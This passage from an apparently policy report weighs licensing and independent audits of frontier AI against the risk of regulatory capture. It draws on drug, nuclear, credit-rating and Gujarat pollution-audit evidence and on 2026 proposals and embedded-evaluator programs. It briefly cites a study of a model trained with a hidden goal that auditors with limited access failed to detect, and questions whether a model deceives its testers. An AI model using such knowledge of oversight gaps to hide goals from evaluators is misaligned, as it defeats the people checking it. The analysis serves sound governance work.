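Part of *v* is uncertainty about the product, and the rest is uncertainty about the company, which shrinks with every product the company submits. Suppose each part equals 1, *σ*² equals 1, and, to simplify Carpenter's rule, officials approve a safe product once *S* falls to 0.5. A company they know perfectly starts with *v* = 1 and needs one round of testing, while a newcomer with an identical product starts with *v* = 2 and needs one and a half. The newcomer waits 50 percent longer even though officials show no favoritism. Carpenter finds that a familiar company can keep this advantage even if its safety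 record is somewhat below average.

The second advantage goes to whoever enters a market first. Suppose 100,000 people have an untreatable disease, and the first drug cures half of them. In the model, patients who have a treatment stop pressing the agency for another one. A second, equally good drug can cure only 25,000 of the remaining 50,000, and a third only 12,500. Officials gain less from each new approval, so they are in less of a hurry. Leaving aside drugs still in development, a second drug would be worth as much to the agency as the first only if it cured all 50,000 remaining patients.

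An honest agency and a captured one can therefore produce the same pattern in the data, but Carpenter suggests ways to tell them apart. If the agency is only learning, the advantage of large companies should shrink or disappear once researchers account for how many products each company has submitted before. The advantage of early entrants should depend on how well patients are organized rather than how well companies are. He cites a study by Mary Olson of drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, in which companies with more applications got faster decisions. But those companies also had more employees, so the result alone does not rule out influence. An innocent explanation for part of an advantage does not rule out capture either, because in Carpenter's model a company's political clout increases the benefit it gets from entering early.

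An AI agency would soon know OpenAI, Google and Anthropic well, even if its officials were shielded from politics. That familiarity is useful only if a developer's next model resembles its last. An agency that trusted a company because its weaker models had been safe could approve a stronger, dangerous one too quickly. Familiarity with established companies would also put newcomers at a disadvantage, which the agency could reduce by letting them take the official tests early, so that they have a record before they first apply.

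### What licensing did to medicines

The best-known evidence on the harms of licensing comes from the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. In 1973, Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs with what earlier market trends would have predicted. The number had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16, and he attributed the drop to the law. He found little evidence that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market, and estimated that its net effect on patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines.

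Critics pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain, which suggests that regulation caused only part of the American decline. The FDA also reviewed about 3,400 products that it had approved for safety alone before 1962, and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

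Peltzman's study therefore supports the claim that approval rules can prevent useful inventions without anyone noticing the loss, but it does not settle whether the 1962 law did more harm than good. Carpenter cites Thomas's finding that innovation fell more at small companies than at large ones. Stigler's theory predicts this pattern, but expensive trials would also have produced it.

Under a 1992 law, drug companies agreed to pay fees for reviews, and the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions. According to the General Accounting Office, the audit office of Congress, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The fees were probably not the only cause. In an interview on WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Carpenter attributed the faster decisions of the past 50 years to computers, more staff and changes in the rules.

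Faster approval seems to have helped patients overall. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life and lost at most 56,000. The audit office found that companies withdrew about 3.5 percent of new drugs for safety reasons in the eight years after the law and 3.1 percent in the eight years before. But Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main finding. If the researchers are right, a deadline can make some decisions worse even if the system improves on average.

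None of these studies shows that the fees bought favorable decisions, since a company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug. The fees may influence the agency indirectly, because they now pay for most of the drug review program, Congress has to renew them every five years, and the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry first.

### What licensing did to nuclear power

Nuclear licensing has been lenient in some cases and expensively cautious in others. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power. Critics thought the two jobs conflicted, and Congress gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

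The separation did not remove the pressure. In 2001, the new commission's staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an early inspection, but the commission let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner financial loss. This finding is unusually direct evidence about a regulator's motive, but it concerns one decision, and Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires a repeated pattern.

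The Shoreham plant on Long Island had the opposite problem. Its owner spent more than $5 billion building it and obtained a full operating license in 1989, but never ran it commercially. Local and state officials had refused to cooperate on evacuation plans, and the state arranged to close it. Companies then needed separate permits to build and operate a plant, so they could spend billions before learning whether they could sell any power. In 1989 the commission created a combined license that settles most questions before construction.

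Preparing an application is also expensive. The reactor company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor design for certification, and the process took from the end of 2016 to January 2023. However, licensing and safety rules explain only part of the rise in nuclear power's costs. In a 2020 study of American plants, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues traced over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of labor.

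Licensing frontier AI raises a problem like Shoreham's. If officials decide only after a developer has spent $1 billion on training, refusing a license wastes that money, and the company will fight hard to prevent it. If they decide before training, the company has less to lose, but nobody yet knows what the model can do. A two-stage license could allow training under security conditions and leave the decision on release for later, but officials would still face pressure at the second stage.

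### Three federal positions in 2026

Current federal policy is to have no licensing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of June 2, sets up classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses these tests to decide which models to designate as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on this process authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release.

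The order became weaker as officials drafted it. Some of them had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, although the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* says officials had considered a 90-day review. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, says Trump rejected a draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) cites reports that the White House edited the order to address industry concerns.

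These changes moved toward what the industry wanted, which is consistent with rule-blocking capture. But the reports do not establish which company asked for what, and Sacks may have objected out of conviction. Nobody has shown that 90 days would have served the public better than 30.

Although the system is voluntary, Mondaq expects developers to feel obliged to take part, because refusing could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputations. The export controls that forced Anthropic to shut down two models weeks later gave developers another reason to cooperate.

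Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants to make the reviews mandatory. In *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he acknowledged that responsible companies would cooperate with the government, but argued that it could not rely on every company to do so. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which he and Republican Mike Lawler introduced on November 10. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do so, which could be extended once by another 30. A substantial modification to the model would require a new review.

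Under the bill, a developer could generally release its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, so the review would work much like a license. Gottheimer nevertheless says the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", as quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. In support of using the NSA, he points out that outside testing organizations lack the necessary capacity and security clearances. But the NSA also spies on foreign computer networks, so it may want to use some of the abilities it is supposed to guard against.

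Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter framework, Congress would grant ten-year licenses to companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would grant them to the rest. Charter fees would fund the authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Executives would certify their company's compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. The framework would also bar a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and would reserve board seats for a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.

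Jayapal models her system on national banks, but a federal agency charters those banks, not Congress. The comparison therefore fits the smaller companies better than the billion-dollar ones. American states once chartered banks through individual acts of their legislatures, and politicians used the charters to reward allies. In 1838 New York replaced this system with a general law that let anyone who met its conditions open a bank. A vote in Congress on each large AI company would bring back the old problem, because members could trade their support for favors to their districts or campaigns.

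Some senators have considered similar powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

### Limiting officials' discretion

A licensing law can restrict how officials use their power, but every restriction has a cost.

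Published criteria let outsiders check whether an agency treats companies alike. They also let developers train a model to pass a test without making it safer, and a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. The June order avoids these problems by keeping its benchmarks classified. As a result, the public cannot tell whether the NSA applies them evenly, so a favor to one company could go unnoticed. A law could instead make the standard and the procedure public, keep the test questions secret, and let an inspector general with the right clearances compare decisions across companies.

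A deadline prevents officials from using delay to extract concessions, but the law must also specify what happens if they miss it. Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer could then release its model. Suppose the agency receives 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and a full review catches a dangerous model four times out of five. If the agency reviews all 20, a dangerous model gets through about once every five years. If it finishes only 15 and the other five are released by default, one gets through about once every two and a half years. The industry could bring this about by lobbying Congress to cut the agency's budget, without having to persuade any reviewers.

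American drug law once had the same default. Under the 1938 act, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She resisted dozens of calls and visits from the company until evidence arrived that the drug caused severe birth defects. The 1962 amendments abolished automatic approval.

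The opposite default keeps a model off the market until officials decide. This protects the public from unreviewed models, but it lets a slow or hostile agency block a product without ever refusing it. One compromise would allow release only to a limited group of vetted users if the deadline passes without a decision. Another would pause the countdown to the deadline while the developer owes the agency information, so that a company could not gain by answering slowly.

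Written reasons for licensing decisions make favoritism easier to detect, because an official who treats two similar models differently has to explain why. They take time to write, though, and may reveal trade secrets or describe a weakness that attackers could exploit. Officials who expect a lawsuit may also give reasons that are easy to defend instead of the ones that persuaded them. Publishing a redacted version and giving the full one to a court would reduce the risk of revealing trade secrets or weaknesses.

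Appeals usually correct mistaken refusals but not mistaken approvals. A developer has the money and the motive to challenge a refusal, while the people endangered by a bad approval may not know about it or may have no right to sue. An official who wants to avoid losing in court will therefore lean toward approval. Legislators could let a public advocate or a state attorney general appeal approvals too, though a developer might encourage such appeals to delay a competitor's model.

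An expiry date forces officials to review a decision that new evidence may have made outdated. It also makes the company reapply, so lobbying becomes a regular expense. Jayapal's ten-year term is long for AI. A charter granted at the end of 2016, before OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, would only now be expiring. A one-year term would keep up with the technology better but would put the whole company at risk every year. Model licenses can expire sooner than company charters because a company has less to lose if one isn't renewed.

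### The four questions applied to licensing

If a new model would earn $10 million a day, extending its review by 30 days would cost the developer $300 million. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a company that has to spend $5 to give an official $1 of benefit could offer the official up to $60 million in benefits to avoid that delay. Short reviews and licenses limited to particular functions would reduce that amount, while a charter for the whole company would increase it.

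Gottheimer's bill would do the most to give the government its own information, because NSA staff could test the model themselves. The developer would still know far more about how it trained the model, and Congress and the public would have to rely on the NSA's account of any classified results.

None of the three plans lets a developer pick its reviewer, which avoids a problem that private auditors face. But under Jayapal's plan, companies' fees would fund the charter authority. A fixed fee owed whatever the outcome would not reward lenient decisions, but an authority that depended on fees would still lose income whenever it revoked a charter.

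Any president can revoke the June order, including its ban on mandatory licensing. Gottheimer's bill would rely on review by the NSA, whose director the president can dismiss. Under Jayapal's proposal, the largest companies would need approval from Congress, whose members run in elections that AI companies and their investors already help finance.

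## Independent audits: who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

In an independent audit, an outside party examines whether a developer meets a stated standard or its own published commitments. The auditor gives an opinion, and officials, courts and customers decide what to do about it. The auditor cannot keep a model off the market, so a developer has less to lose from a bad audit than from being refused a license. But the developer also has more ways to avoid a bad result, since it can usually choose its auditor but cannot choose which official reviews its license application.

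### What an AI auditor examines

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. A full audit looks at the company as well as the model. It can cover four subjects, which call for different evidence:

| Subject | Typical question | Access the auditor needs | Can a second auditor repeat the work? |
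|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the published safety framework | Did the company run the tests it promised? | Internal records and staff interviews | Yes, if the company keeps its records |
| Adequacy of the framework | Would the promised tests and safeguards be enough? | Risk assessments and the reasoning behind them | Only partly, because experts disagree |
| Model behavior | Can the model break into a network or deceive its testers? | The model, including versions without safeguards | Yes, on a saved copy |
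| Security | Could a thief or an employee copy the weights? | Access logs and permission to attempt a break-in | Partly, because systems change |

Compliance is the easiest of these to judge, but a developer can comply perfectly with a framework that commits it to very little. Adequacy matters more and is more open to argument, so a developer that wants a favorable report will find that part of the report easier to influence.

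Auditors have often had much less access than the table suggests. The nonprofit METR said it had only "limited access" for an evaluation in 2024 (Jackson 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). By June 2026, when METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk (METR 2026). But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication.

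A small experiment suggests that auditors' access to a model can affect what they find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the team that could only send the model questions did not. Four teams are too few to measure the size of the effect.

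### When the audited company picks and pays

An auditor who finds a serious problem has to weigh the cost of reporting it against the risk of hiding it. Let *V* be the value of the client's future business and *p* the probability that an honest report would lose that business. Let *q* be the probability that someone discovers a false report, and *F* the penalty the auditor would then suffer, including fines and the loss of other clients. Honesty pays, in purely financial terms, if

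*q* × *F* ≥ *p* × *V*

Suppose a developer's contract earns the auditor $2 million a year in profit and would run for another five years, so the future profit at stake, *V*, is $10 million. If an unfavorable report has a 50 percent chance of ending the contract, honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a false report has a 5 percent chance of being discovered and the penalty is $20 million, the expected penalty is $1 million. The auditor is therefore $4 million better off, on average, filing the false report.

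Lawmakers can close this gap by requiring re-checks frequent enough to raise the chance of discovery to 25 percent. A penalty of $100 million would also be enough in theory, but many auditors could not pay it, and a penalty larger than an auditor's assets deters no more than one equal to them. If a public body assigned the auditor and the developer could not dismiss it, *p* would fall to zero and the auditor would lose nothing by reporting honestly.

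The developer could still offer the auditor a reward for staying silent. In the licensing example, a company facing a 30-day delay could afford to give an official up to $60 million in benefits, far more than this auditor's expected penalty of $1 million. Assigning auditors therefore has to be combined with checks on their work.

Auditors can depend on AI companies for more than money, so a rule against accepting fees would not remove the pressure to stay on good terms with them. METR has long declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access to models and computing credits, and it cannot study frontier models without the companies' cooperation. Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill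 switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different incentives make auditors more honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state's pollution regulator.

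The system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed new certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and it could close plants that broke the rules or cut off their water and electricity. Yet a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of only about 24,000 (roughly $480) for an audit. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

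Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that appeared to be subject to the audit rule, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants under the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

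1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool of money paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

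Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning those plants' auditors. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 7 percent of the old-system plants as above the legal limit, but 59 percent were above it in the re-checks. Auditors had placed 73 percent of readings just below the limit, compared with 19 percent in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, the compliance rate was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the re-checks.

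The new system reduced this false reporting by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But auditors under the new system still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. A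 few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping their readings shrinks the overall effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system rose sharply when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus itself mattered, but the experiment did not test it separately. The old safeguards of certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion did not keep auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them and nobody checked their readings.

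### What would carry over to frontier AI

Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A levy on each frontier developer could fund flat fees, and companies of that size could easily afford it.

Random assignment would work less well for frontier AI. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms during the experiment, and they all took the same kinds of readings. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialize in different risks, so a lottery could send a biosecurity group to inspect computer networks. An auditor assigned to one developer may also want another's cooperation the next year, which gives it a reason to avoid a reputation for severity. A public body could instead match auditors to tasks and appoint them for a fixed term. This would keep the most useful feature of the experiment, that the audited company could not dismiss the auditor.

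Re-checks suit tests of model behavior, because a second team can run the same test on a saved copy of the model. They do not suit judgments about whether a safety framework is adequate, because a second honest auditor may reach a different conclusion. A handful of audits a year is also too few to calculate accuracy bonuses reliably, whereas the researchers in Gujarat had more than 13,000 readings.

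Another way to check an auditor is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by David Rahman that shows in theory how a supervisor can use such secret tests. For AI, an overseer could commission a model with a hidden flaw, like the one Marks and colleagues built, and include it among the models an auditor examines. This would catch incompetence as well as dishonesty. It would be weaker evidence of whether the auditor would be equally frank about a real product that a client wanted to sell.

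The overseer must also be willing to act on honest reports. The Gujarat regulator sometimes cut off a plant's electricity, so its threats were credible. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The Gujarat results support her claim, since the plants facing the heaviest penalties cut their pollution most.

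### Rating agencies and accountants

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, show what can happen when nobody changes the auditor's incentives. Investors once paid for ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

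The conflict became more serious when a few large banks started buying ratings for huge numbers of mortgage securities. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. That figure alone does not prove bias, because many people who did not sell ratings also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that offer more direct evidence. One found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

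In May 2010, before the Gujarat experiment had produced results, the US Senate voted to apply the same main idea to rating agencies. It voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign them to new securities of this kind. The final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, never adopted the plan.

Congress went further in accounting after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, having hidden debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to expose. Andersen had earned about $52 million from Enron in the previous year, more than half of it for work other than auditing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that registers auditors of public companies, sets standards for them, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The SEC appoints the board's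 members, and the board gets most of its money from fees on public companies. The law also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors.

The board increases the chance of discovery and the penalty in the inequality, but *V* remains large because the client still pays the auditor. Three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, which would have limited *V*, but Congress required firms to rotate only the partners in charge.

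Inspections do seem to help. Some countries used to block the board's inspectors. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) found that, among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Still, inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 46 percent of the audits they examined in 2023. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately inspects risky ones.

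Auditors can also target the body that oversees them. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. They got the lists from former board employees whom KPMG had hired and from a current one who was seeking a job there. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Any public body that checks AI auditors will need rules on where its own inspectors, as well as the auditors, can work after they leave.

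### The rules in California and Europe

California now regulates who may audit AI, but does not require developers to have an audit. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, whose sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said industry should not "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The same day, he signed SB 813, which creates a higher, voluntary credential for private verifiers. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give the attorney general the full report on request, according to a summary on LegiPlex.

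AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may conduct or sell such audits in California, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Auditors must list their qualifications and describe their procedures when they register, and keep their reports for at least ten years. An auditor may not accept an audit if a financial, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

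The report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, along with the remedies for any deficiencies. It must also state whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

These rules resemble the safeguards that Gujarat had on paper. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the summary mentions no routine re-checks of the auditor's findings. The 12-month rule applies to people moving from a developer to an auditor, but an auditor hoping for a job at the developer has at least as strong a reason to be lenient. Sarbanes-Oxley partly covers that case by barring an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past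 year. California could add a similar rule.

Developers of models that pose a systemic risk can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test these models. They can skip the external testing if a model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from delaying a model, but it also gives companies a reason not to search hard.

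The developer picks the evaluator under the code too, but the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this when a developer's documents leave the developer's compliance in doubt, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can also demand access to the source code. A developer that knows officials may repeat its tests has a reason to choose a competent evaluator, provided the Commission evaluates models often enough.

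### Public or private evaluators

AP reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage runs, supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, argues that oversight is getting harder because people find it more difficult to understand why models act as they do as the models grow more powerful. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest involves a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks that could detect deception by the company. AVERI develops standards and does not sell audits, so it has less to gain from a mandate than an audit firm would. This partly answers Levine's worry that auditors will lobby for complicated rules.

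Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) studied auditing in nine industries to decide which AI auditing tasks governments should do themselves. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, because the information is sensitive and a developer's claims are expensive to verify. Under public oversight, private firms could audit company governance and security, where other industries already have experience, and run tests that need only ordinary access to a model. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

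This division fits the evidence on incentives fairly well, since it gives officials the work where a private auditor's failure to report a problem would be most dangerous. But the case for it rests on comparisons with other industries, and nobody has measured whether public evaluators find more problems in AI models than private ones do.

Public inspection has weaknesses too, and adding inspectors will not help much if they look in the wrong places. Gujarat introduced private audits because its government inspections seemed to be failing. In a parallel experiment, published in 2018, the same researchers doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and found that compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had been fairly good at choosing the worst polluters to inspect, and inspectors found fewer of them on the extra visits, which the researchers assigned at random.

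### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In 2026, several companies began moving outside evaluators into their offices. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this in a September essay, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". The FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI supports, would make embedded evaluators a federal requirement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors. It can instead show the information to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants these evaluators to have relevant expertise and to own no equity in the company they assess.

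Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, needs permission to publish. Reuters previously reported that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for their trade secrets.

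OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, and critics say that none matches Altman's promise. Apollo will spend four months inside the company, but OpenAI will choose which employees it can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

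Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

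Limits on interviews matter because a worried employee can tell an evaluator which test to repeat or which document to request. If the company decides who may talk to the evaluator, it can prevent that conversation without hiding any files.

Even generous access is of little use if auditors have too few people. When METR staff and another researcher investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomes Anthropic's program but argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

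California Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on September 18, asked for advice by November 16 on whether to require frontier developers to host a designated embedded evaluator on site. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the other ideas under study, including outside verification of the safety documents that developers already file. The order also sped up work on AB 1405, so the auditor registry is due by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

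Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Newsom released the recommendations on November 18 and that they call for mandatory independent testing during a model's training, development and deployment. CalMatters adds that the four experts behind them want the state to license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence or technical competence. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, which would address the conflict that AB 1405 leaves in place. The recommendations will bind developers only if the legislature enacts them.

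Another recommendation is to fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. This would be reasonable if audits were compulsory, but while they are voluntary, it would discourage companies from buying them.

In his November 30 outline, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had already adopted some of the rules he wants Congress to impose on all frontier developers (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). A company that already hosts evaluators would find it easier than its competitors to meet a mandate. That gives Anthropic the motive Sunstein describes, though the mandate could still benefit the public.

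### Better access against growing familiarity

Evaluators who work inside a company learn more, but they also form friendships with its staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. That should help the evaluators find problems, but it may also make them more reluctant to embarrass the people who helped them.

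The public benefits only if an evaluator both finds a problem and reports it. Suppose an outside tester finds 30 percent of serious problems and reports 90 percent of those, so the public learns of 27 percent. If an embedded evaluator finds 80 percent and reports 60 percent of those, the public learns of 48 percent. Better access can therefore make up for a considerable loss of independence, but in this example the embedded evaluator reveals less than the outside tester if familiarity pushes its reporting rate below about 34 percent.

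Nobody has measured these rates for AI, but evidence from other industries shows that the danger is real. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analyzed almost 17,000 audits of working conditions in suppliers' factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the audit team had visited the factory before. The auditors' assignments were not random, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

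Anthropic compares its program to the practice of stationing government examiners permanently inside large banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and hesitated to speak up. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks. The examiners were public employees, but not being hired or paid by the banks did not protect them from capture.

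Rotating evaluators can limit how familiar they become with a company, but new evaluators need time to learn its systems. Replacing part of the team every six months would be a workable compromise, since experienced members would always work alongside newcomers. A second team outside the company could repeat some of the tests and question any finding that the embedded team had softened. Developers may object that each newcomer could leak secrets, which is a fair concern for model weights but a weaker one for records of safety decisions.

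### How audits fare on the four questions

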